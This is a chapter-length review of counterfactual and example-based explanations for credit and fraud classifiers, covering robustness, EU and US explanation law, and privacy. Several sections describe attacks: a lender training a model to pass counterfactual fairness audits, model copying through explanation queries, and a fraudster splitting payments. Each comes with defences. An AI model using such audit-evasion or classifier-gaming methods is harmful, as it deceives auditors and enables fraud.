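In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues explained a classifier's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend by counting the outcomes of people in the training data with identical features. According to one explanation, ten people had the same features as a defendant called Iliana, and six of them had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. This could happen because the classifier didn't work by counting identical people.

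Participants judged these explanations the least fair of four kinds. One participant objected that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 others, just over half of whom had reoffended. Participants in a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues had also judged these explanations the least fair of four kinds.

Dodge argues that similar cases describe a decision without justifying it. Four of the ten people like Iliana did not reoffend, and nothing in the explanation shows which group she belongs to. Treating the other six as proof would be the fallacy of "proof by example".

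Dodge also doubts that distance means much. A step of a given length changes the decision near the boundary but not far from it. If the data leave out something important, cases that look close may be very different. Two drivers of the same age and mileage would be near neighbours for an insurer that doesn't know that one of them drinks heavily. Dodge concludes that only nearest-neighbour classifiers and similar systems should explain their decisions with cases.

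This is a strong argument against giving Iliana a similar case as the reason for a decision about her, but a weaker one against showing past cases to a fraud analyst, who wants evidence about whether the classifier is right. For the analyst, the contradictory 16% may be the most useful explanations, because they point to a possible mistake. Chen and colleagues' participants used neighbours this way when the model had been wrong about them. The low fairness ratings aren't clearly a fault of the explanations either, since people who learn that a prediction rests on weak evidence have good reason to think it unfair.

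One alternative Dodge prefers is a counterfactual that states which change to a single feature would have changed the prediction, but counterfactuals can mislead in other ways.

### Many valid counterfactuals

Of the query case's valid counterfactuals, one draws attention to the size of the payment and another to the merchant.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten counterfactual methods, SHAP and Anchors on 40 datasets and two kinds of model, which gave more than 192,000 explanations. They found "alarmingly high" disagreement between the methods, which depended mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm. Someone choosing among several counterfactuals could include features they wanted to show and leave out features they wanted to hide.

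Whether having several possible explanations is a problem depends on who chooses among them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, discuss situations where the two sides' interests conflict, as when a bank refuses a loan. The bank can shape the explanation by choosing the algorithm. A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing, so for them a choice of explanations is mostly a benefit. Fernández-Loría and colleagues don't regard multiple counterfactuals as a problem in themselves, and Wachter and colleagues suggested that several varied ones may help more than the single closest. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes an ensemble that collects counterfactuals from several methods and selects among them, with results competitive with those of the best single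 methods.

A bank can still hide revealing counterfactuals. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Bob has also found that the model would have accepted her if she were a man. He claims to prefer counterfactuals that change the fewest features, so he should have shown her the second one, which changes only one.

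Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to such a rule. They use a fixed measure of quality and a fixed way of breaking ties to rank all the counterfactuals that the permitted models and methods can produce for a case. Any explanation other than the top-ranked one is cherry-picked. The definition is exact, but an auditor knows only the rule that the provider claims to have used.

They used census data to test whether an auditor could detect a provider who secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could rerun the procedure and see that closer ones existed. When the provider claimed to change the fewest features, the auditor could detect the deception in none of the first ten cases, because the hidden and reported counterfactuals changed equally many features, and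 in only eight of the first 100. The fraud example has the same weakness, since "fewest features changed" allows either the amount or the merchant.

Cherry-picking is even harder to detect if the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs. In each pair, one run could change any feature, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so by that measure the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones.

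Rerunning a provider's program can confirm that it produces the reported counterfactual, but not whether the provider made other runs and threw them away. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the choices in advance, through declared seeds and common standards for each industry. They also want providers to state the search budget as a number of iterations rather than seconds, because a time limit gives different results on different computers.

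### Counterfactuals in regions without data

Suppose the bank replaces its linear classifier with a random forest. Because of a quirk in its trees, the forest accepts payments between 1.30 and 1.35 but flags those just above and below, although no legitimate payment in the training data fell in that range. The closest counterfactual would lower the amount from 1.6 to 1.35. This describes the forest correctly, but a reader could infer that smaller payments are safe, when the forest would still flag a payment of 1.2, even a legitimate one.

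Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a path leads from it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. For the original linear classifier, every counterfactual is justified by C, because the unflagged payments form a single region.

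One test for unjustified counterfactuals draws many random points around the query case, out to the nearest correctly classified case of another class. It links neighbouring points of that class into chains and checks which chains lead to a real case. If a chain doesn't, the test widens the area and repeats these steps.

Across four datasets, between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest share was for data on criminal reoffending, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of cases also varied by classifier, and on housing data it was 63% for a random forest and 29% for a support vector machine.

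These figures measure how often a method could go wrong. To see how often methods do go wrong, Laugel and colleagues ran three counterfactual methods on the riskiest cases, those where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the housing and reoffending data, 84% to 100% of the results were justified. The lowest share on any dataset was 63%, for iris flowers. The methods do produce unjustified counterfactuals, but less often than the first figures suggest. The tests covered only data with few features.

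Laugel and colleagues saw no fully satisfactory solution and recommended using the training data in the meantime. A native counterfactual that the classifier got right is always justified, but like C, it is usually farther from the query case. Zhu and colleagues' policy of withholding explanations where the model lacks data also helps, although it leaves some people with no explanation. A developer might want to see unjustified counterfactuals anyway, because they expose faults in the classifier.

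### Small changes to the case

Two nearly identical cases can get very different counterfactuals, even from an exact method. With the decision tree described earlier, the closest counterfactual to the query case lowers the merchant's novelty by 0.3, to 0.5. If the novelty had been 0.95, it would have had to fall by 0.45 to reach 0.5, so the closest counterfactual would instead lower the amount by 0.4.

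The two counterfactuals here require changes of almost the same size, and showing both would remove the confusion. The problem is worse for methods that improve a counterfactual step by step, such as Wachter and colleagues' optimisation, because slightly different starting points can lead to counterfactuals that differ greatly in distance as well as content.

### Changes to the model

A counterfactual can also stop working when the model changes. Suppose the bank tells a customer that it would not have flagged a payment at (0.79, 0.8), which has a score of −0.015. The bank then retrains the classifier, and the weight on the amount rises from 1.5 to 1.6. The same payment now scores 0.064, so the classifier flags it. NICE's counterfactual at (0.7, 0.8) would still go unflagged, with a score of −0.08, though it requires a slightly larger change.

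This matters most to people who need time to act, such as loan applicants. A robust counterfactual is one that works for every model in a set *F* of plausible future models. In Artelt and colleagues' formulation, finding the best one means solving

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f′(x′) = y′ for every f′ in F,

where y′ is the desired class. Methods differ mainly in what they put in *F*.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six robust methods with two ordinary ones. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals, and tested them on 200 changed versions of each network. The changes included small random adjustments to the parameters, retraining on resampled data, and new architectures. The table gives results for home-equity loans and breast cancer. "Survived" is the average share of initially valid counterfactuals that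 remained valid, and distance is the average change per feature, usually measured in MADs.

| Method | What it guards against | Loans: survived | Loans: distance | Cancer: survived | Cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | nothing | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| Nearest neighbour | nothing | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| RBR | shifts in the data near the boundary | 67% | 0.49 | 77% | 1.10 |
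| ROAR-LIME | changes to a local linear model | 93% | 0.48 | 95% | 1.23 |
| APΔS | random small parameter changes | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| RNCE | every parameter change within a small limit | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
| BetaRCE | disagreement among 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RobX, balanced | unstable predictions around the counterfactual | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | the same, with a higher threshold | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

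RobX runs the classifier on many slightly altered copies of a candidate counterfactual. If the probability of the desired class is too low or varies too much across the copies, RobX moves the candidate towards a training case that passes the same test. BetaRCE, from 2025, looks for a point that a retrained model would very probably still assign to the desired class.

On the loan data, the balanced version of RobX has roughly double the survival rate of Wachter and colleagues' method, but more than double the distance. The greater distance could mean that an applicant has to save twice as much. The strict version adds another 43% to the distance with no visible gain in survival.

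APΔS seems to avoid this trade-off on the loan data, where it produces the closest counterfactuals and 95% of them survive. On the cancer data, only 59% survive, and only 11% survive retraining from a new random start. The method needs an estimate of how far the parameters may move, and this estimate was about six times as large for the loan networks as for the cancer networks, which probably explains much of the difference. Its guarantee covers only small parameter changes, which altered 0.95% of test predictions in the benchmark, compared with 4.9% for retraining on resampled data.

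A survival rate can also mislead because it leaves out counterfactuals that were invalid before the model changed. On a wine dataset, 93% of ROAR-LIME's valid counterfactuals survived, but only 73% of its counterfactuals were valid initially, so 68% of requests produced a lasting counterfactual.

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method for finding plausible points on which a chosen share of retrained models agree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that returns a region of valid counterfactuals, so a person who slightly misses the recommended values can still get the desired outcome.

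All these methods have trouble if the data change over time. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) generated counterfactuals with RobX and then let the data drift. On a stream in which the true boundary between the classes gradually rotates, the share that remained valid fell to 29% for logistic regression and 35% for an adaptive decision tree. Kostrzewa and Zięba's changed models, by contrast, all learned from the same datasets as the originals.

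Updating the counterfactuals as the data drifted prevented most of this loss, though the updated ones were further from the original cases. But new advice may not help an applicant much after six months of following the old advice. A lender could instead promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, which would protect applicants without requiring them to make a larger change.

### Models built to pass an audit

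Auditors sometimes use counterfactuals to check whether a model treats two groups equally. If women who are refused loans would have to change much more than men to be accepted, the model may be unfair. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a dishonest lender can train a model to pass this test while still offering one group an easier route to a loan.

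The attack exploits the sensitivity of step-by-step searches to their starting point. The lender trains the model together with a small change δ to the input, aiming for four results:

1. The model classifies cases accurately.
2. A search that starts from an applicant's real record finds a distant counterfactual, at about the same distance for both groups.
3. A search that starts from the record plus δ finds a close one.
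4. δ is small.

When an auditor runs the counterfactual search on the real records, the two groups appear to be treated equally. The lender adds a perturbation, δ, to the favoured group's records before running the same search. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year produced a counterfactual that was much easier to achieve.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on four search methods and two datasets. One dataset described communities in the United States, and the model predicted whether they had violent crime. With Wachter and colleagues' method, the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others. Adding δ reduced the distance for the other communities about twentyfold, to 1.8. The manipulated model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for one trained without the attack.

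The often-quoted factor of 20 was by far the largest effect. In the other seven combinations of method and dataset, the distance fell by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5, which would still be a serious advantage for a loan applicant.

Slack and colleagues tried three defences on the crime data. Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the record cut the advantage from a factor of 20 to 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the attack, with little effect on accuracy. Using a network with a quarter as many parameters weakened it too, but accuracy dropped from about 80% to 72%.

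An exact search would be a more complete defence. The easy counterfactual is close to both the real record and the altered one, so a method that always finds the closest counterfactual would find it. But an exact search may take too long for large neural networks. The attack also assumes that the lender knows which method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues left open whether it would work against a different one.

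### Changing an input is not the same as acting

Even an accurate, robust counterfactual describes only a change to the classifier's input. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions people make when they treat such a change as advice.

- *Each change to a feature corresponds to an action.* An applicant can raise their income by changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and these have different side effects.
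- *The training data show how features compare.* Dividing by the MAD puts income and length of employment on one scale, but it doesn't measure effort. Earning $5,000 more may be harder for one person than waiting six months, and easier for another.
- *The features matter only to this decision.* Working longer hours may help with a loan and harm the applicant's health.
- *The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes.* In a monotonic model, going further in the recommended direction never hurts. The random forest that let through only a narrow band of payments was not monotonic.

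The first assumption fails even in a simple case. Suppose a lender looks at income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. If the applicant takes a better-paid job, their length of employment goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. If they instead wait for a raise in their current job, both features improve, so a smaller raise than the lender recommended may be enough.

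Karimi and colleagues' answer is causal recourse, which searches for the cheapest action rather than the closest case:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(xₐ) = y′.

Here xₐ describes the person after taking action *a*, including its indirect effects. Calculating xₐ requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that express each feature in terms of its causes and a person-specific term for all other influences.

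For example, suppose a lender approves applicants if income plus twice their savings is at least 60, with both in thousands of euros. An applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 8, which gives 46. An ordinary counterfactual keeps savings fixed and raises income by 14, to 44. Now suppose that higher income leads to higher savings according to

savings = 0.3 × income + u.

1. The applicant's present figures give the personal term: 8 = 0.3 × 30 + u, so u = −1.
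2. Raising income by Δ raises savings by 0.3Δ, while u stays the same.
3. The lender's total therefore rises by Δ + 2 × 0.3Δ = 1.6Δ. It has to rise by 14, so Δ = 8.75.

An income of 38.75 is enough, because savings also grow to about 10.6. The income in the ordinary counterfactual was therefore 5.25 too high. It can also be too low. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and every extra thousand of income reduces savings by 0.2, the total rises by only 0.6Δ. The recommended raise of 14 would then bring the total to 54.4, and the lender would refuse the applicant again. The applicant would need a raise of about 23.

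Artelt and colleagues point out that causal models are often unknown, so someone has to estimate them from data or ask experts to specify them. Estimates from data can mislead. For example, past applications may show that people with higher incomes have more savings, but both may be higher because those people are older. A raise might then do less for savings than the data suggest. Karimi and colleagues showed that, without the true causal equations, no method can guarantee that a recommended action will work. If we know only which variables affect which, a program can at best choose actions that are likely to succeed.

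Some relationships are known, however. Length of employment grows by one month every month until the person changes jobs, and the ratio of debt to income follows from the two amounts. A lender can build these relationships into its search. Where the relationships are unknown, it can run the classifier on complete scenarios, such as staying in the same job for six months with a specified raise and amount of savings. The applicant can then judge which scenarios they could bring about.

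## What must be disclosed, and what do explanations give away?

European lawyers argued for years about whether a lender has to explain a refusal. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, which isn't binding. In 2016, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that no such right existed. A year later, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which offered a way around the dispute because they didn't require a lender to disclose how its model worked. They expected a counterfactual to reveal little about trade secrets or other people's data.

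### What the GDPR requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

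The Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions, because they cannot effectively contest a decision they don't understand. The explanation must show them which of their data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it.

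The Court said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed, but the ruling doesn't require counterfactuals or guarantee that one will always be enough. Since a counterfactual leaves out the features that stay the same, a bank would be safer also listing the data it used.

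CK also wanted to check that the explanation was true, so an expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list would work much like a set of similar examples, and it could contain other people's personal data. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes information is a trade secret or someone else's protected data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austrian law had done.

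The ruling concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An alert that a fraud analyst reviews may therefore fall outside it. An automatic refusal is more likely to qualify, though the effect of one declined card payment may not be significant enough.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text with amendments up to July 2026, covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can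 apply when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud", in the wording reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. Article 86 therefore probably doesn't cover the bank's card fraud classifier, but it does cover its loan classifier. However, the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists a system that flags public benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a case handler then investigates them.

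The same page classes a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk when a telecoms company uses the scores. But Article 86 refers to a decision "taken by the deployer", and in a case like CK's the agency deploys the system while the phone company makes the decision. It is unclear which would owe the explanation, so the GDPR may remain the more useful law for someone like her.

The AI Act's timing may also make Article 86 hard to rely on. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and regulate Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter and was not postponed, but the right it grants depends on those classification rules. Systems already in use before 2 December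 2027 come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that makes no significant design changes to an old credit model may therefore avoid Article 86 for years, but the GDPR still applies to it.

Article 86 also doesn't define a "clear and meaningful" explanation. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR should apply here too, and that an explanation should contain enough information for the person to recognise a breach of their rights. BEUC wants official guidelines to confirm this. A counterfactual alone would rarely meet that standard, because it wouldn't show, for example, that nobody had properly supervised the system.

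### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law is older and narrower. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A typical reason is that card balances were too high compared with credit limits. A lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

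Such a reason is closer to a feature attribution than to a counterfactual, because it identifies a factor but not how much that factor would have had to change. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, one acceptable way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified.

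Take the lender that requires income plus twice savings to reach 60. Suppose that applicants who just qualify average 40 points for income and 20 for savings. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 8 gets 30 and 16 points, which is 10 below the average for income and 4 below for savings, so the lender would give income as the first reason. The counterfactual also shows that an income of 44 would have been enough with the same savings. American applicants could benefit from knowing this, but the rule doesn't require the lender to tell them.

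### Other people's records

Wachter and colleagues were right that a single counterfactual usually reveals little. The risk is greater when an explanation contains a real person's record or when someone can request many explanations. In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies of this problem. Researchers have used explanations to infer sensitive facts about people, find out who was in the training data, copy models, and reconstruct a complete training set. Some of these attacks work on explanation methods in commercial use. The attacks show what is possible, but the size of the risk depends on the data, the model and the number of queries.

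Similar examples and native counterfactuals are the most direct source of leaks. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and shows them the nearest approved applicant, a 41-year-old vet in the same small town with an income of €58,000. The bank has removed the name, but the refused applicant may know the only vet of that age in town, and would then learn their income. In 2022, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens gave the name "explanation linkage attack" to using the harmless details in an explanation to identify a person and learn the private ones.

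If a tool shows three real cases per query, 1,000 queries can expose the records of at most 3,000 people. The number would usually be lower because the same neighbours appear repeatedly. A counterfactual from NICE typically copies only a few values from a real case, so it exposes less, but in the worst case it returns the whole record.

One defence is to replace exact values with ranges wide enough to fit at least *k* people, a standard called *k*-anonymity. (This *k* is unrelated to the number of neighbours.) The bank could describe payment C as having an amount between 0.5 and 1.0 and a merchant novelty between 0.2 and 0.6. If payments were spread evenly across these ranges, the classifier would let through about 98% of them. But it would flag one at (1.0, 0.6), which scores 0.1, so the explanation is no longer true of every payment it describes. Wider ranges protect people better but make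 this problem worse. Goethals and colleagues found that applying the ranges only to the explanations preserved the explanations' quality better than applying them to the whole dataset.

Another defence is to show a synthetic case. This works well for counterfactuals, which need only be on the other side of the decision boundary, but much less well for similar examples, because nobody knows whether an invented payment was fraud. The generator also must be checked, because Allana and colleagues point out that some models memorise their training data and could reproduce a real record.

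Fraud analysts need real outcomes and can usually open customers' records anyway, so showing them payments A, B and C adds little risk. Showing the same payments to a cardholder would be hard to justify.

### Who was in the training data

Even a generated counterfactual can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its classifier only on patients with a certain disease, for example, this would reveal that the person had the disease. Models often classify training cases more confidently than new ones, which can place the training cases further from the decision boundary. An unusually distant counterfactual therefore suggests that the record was in the training data. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel reported significant leakage of this kind in 2023, on both real and synthetic data.

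The best-known defence is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness so that no individual's record has much effect on the result. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was used. After seeing a result with ε = 0.1, they can be at most 52% sure. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 5 it is over 99%, which is hardly any protection.

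The values of ε add up if producing each explanation uses the training data again. Ten explanations with ε = 0.1 can together leak as much as one with ε = 1. A bank can avoid this by training the classifier with differential privacy. It can then compute any number of counterfactuals from that classifier alone without exceeding the ε used in training. Native counterfactuals still add to the total, because finding each one requires another search of the training data.

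The randomness can make the classifier less accurate, particularly for small groups of people. Adding it to a finished counterfactual instead could push a point such as (0.79, 0.8) back across the boundary, so that the advice no longer works.

### Copying the classifier

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but does not stop anyone from copying the model. A counterfactual is especially useful for copying because it shows where the decision boundary is, while an ordinary prediction shows only which side of it a case is on.

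The fraud classifier is an extreme example because its boundary is a straight line, which two points determine. Anyone who knew it was straight and had two exact counterfactuals, such as (0.8, 0.8) and the point reached by the smallest straight-line change, could predict every later decision, though not the fraud probabilities. More complicated classifiers take more queries, but Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs found in 2020 that counterfactuals allowed accurate copies even with few queries.

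A person who receives one explanation for one real decision can do little with it. The danger comes mainly from online tools that let users request explanations for as many imaginary cases as they like. Limiting the number of queries is one defence, though people can get around it by pooling their answers. Limits also conflict with other goals, such as offering people several counterfactuals and letting auditors rerun the search to check for cherry-picking. It might be sensible to set strict limits for the public and much looser ones for auditors bound by confidentiality.

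### Telling a fraudster what would have passed

People can game a classifier without having a copy of the model. The person whose payment the bank blocked may be a thief, and a precise counterfactual tells them how to avoid the next flag. If the average payment is €60 and the standard deviation is €100, the blocked payment was €220 and the limit at that merchant is about €140. Splitting the €220 into two payments of €110 would let both pass.

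The same kind of advice is much less dangerous for loans. An applicant who really raises their income becomes more able to repay, and the lender can check payslips, whereas splitting a fraudulent payment doesn't make it legitimate. How much a counterfactual helps people cheat depends on whether they can change the feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. A bank could leave easily manipulated features out of what it tells customers, but the decision may have depended on those features.

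The bank could instead give analysts and customers different explanations. The analyst would see the exact counterfactual and the neighbours with their outcomes. The cardholder might be told that the bank had considered the amount and the merchant, that a "normal" amount would have passed, and how to confirm the payment. Warren and colleagues recommended using categories like "normal" anyway, so a vaguer explanation isn't necessarily worse for the customer. Where the GDPR right applies, a court or data protection authority could still demand the details.

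Separate explanations for customers and analysts make it easier for a company to mislead people, as the score sent to CK shows. The customer's version should therefore be a simplified form of the analyst's, based on the same decision, and the company should keep both so that an authority can compare them.
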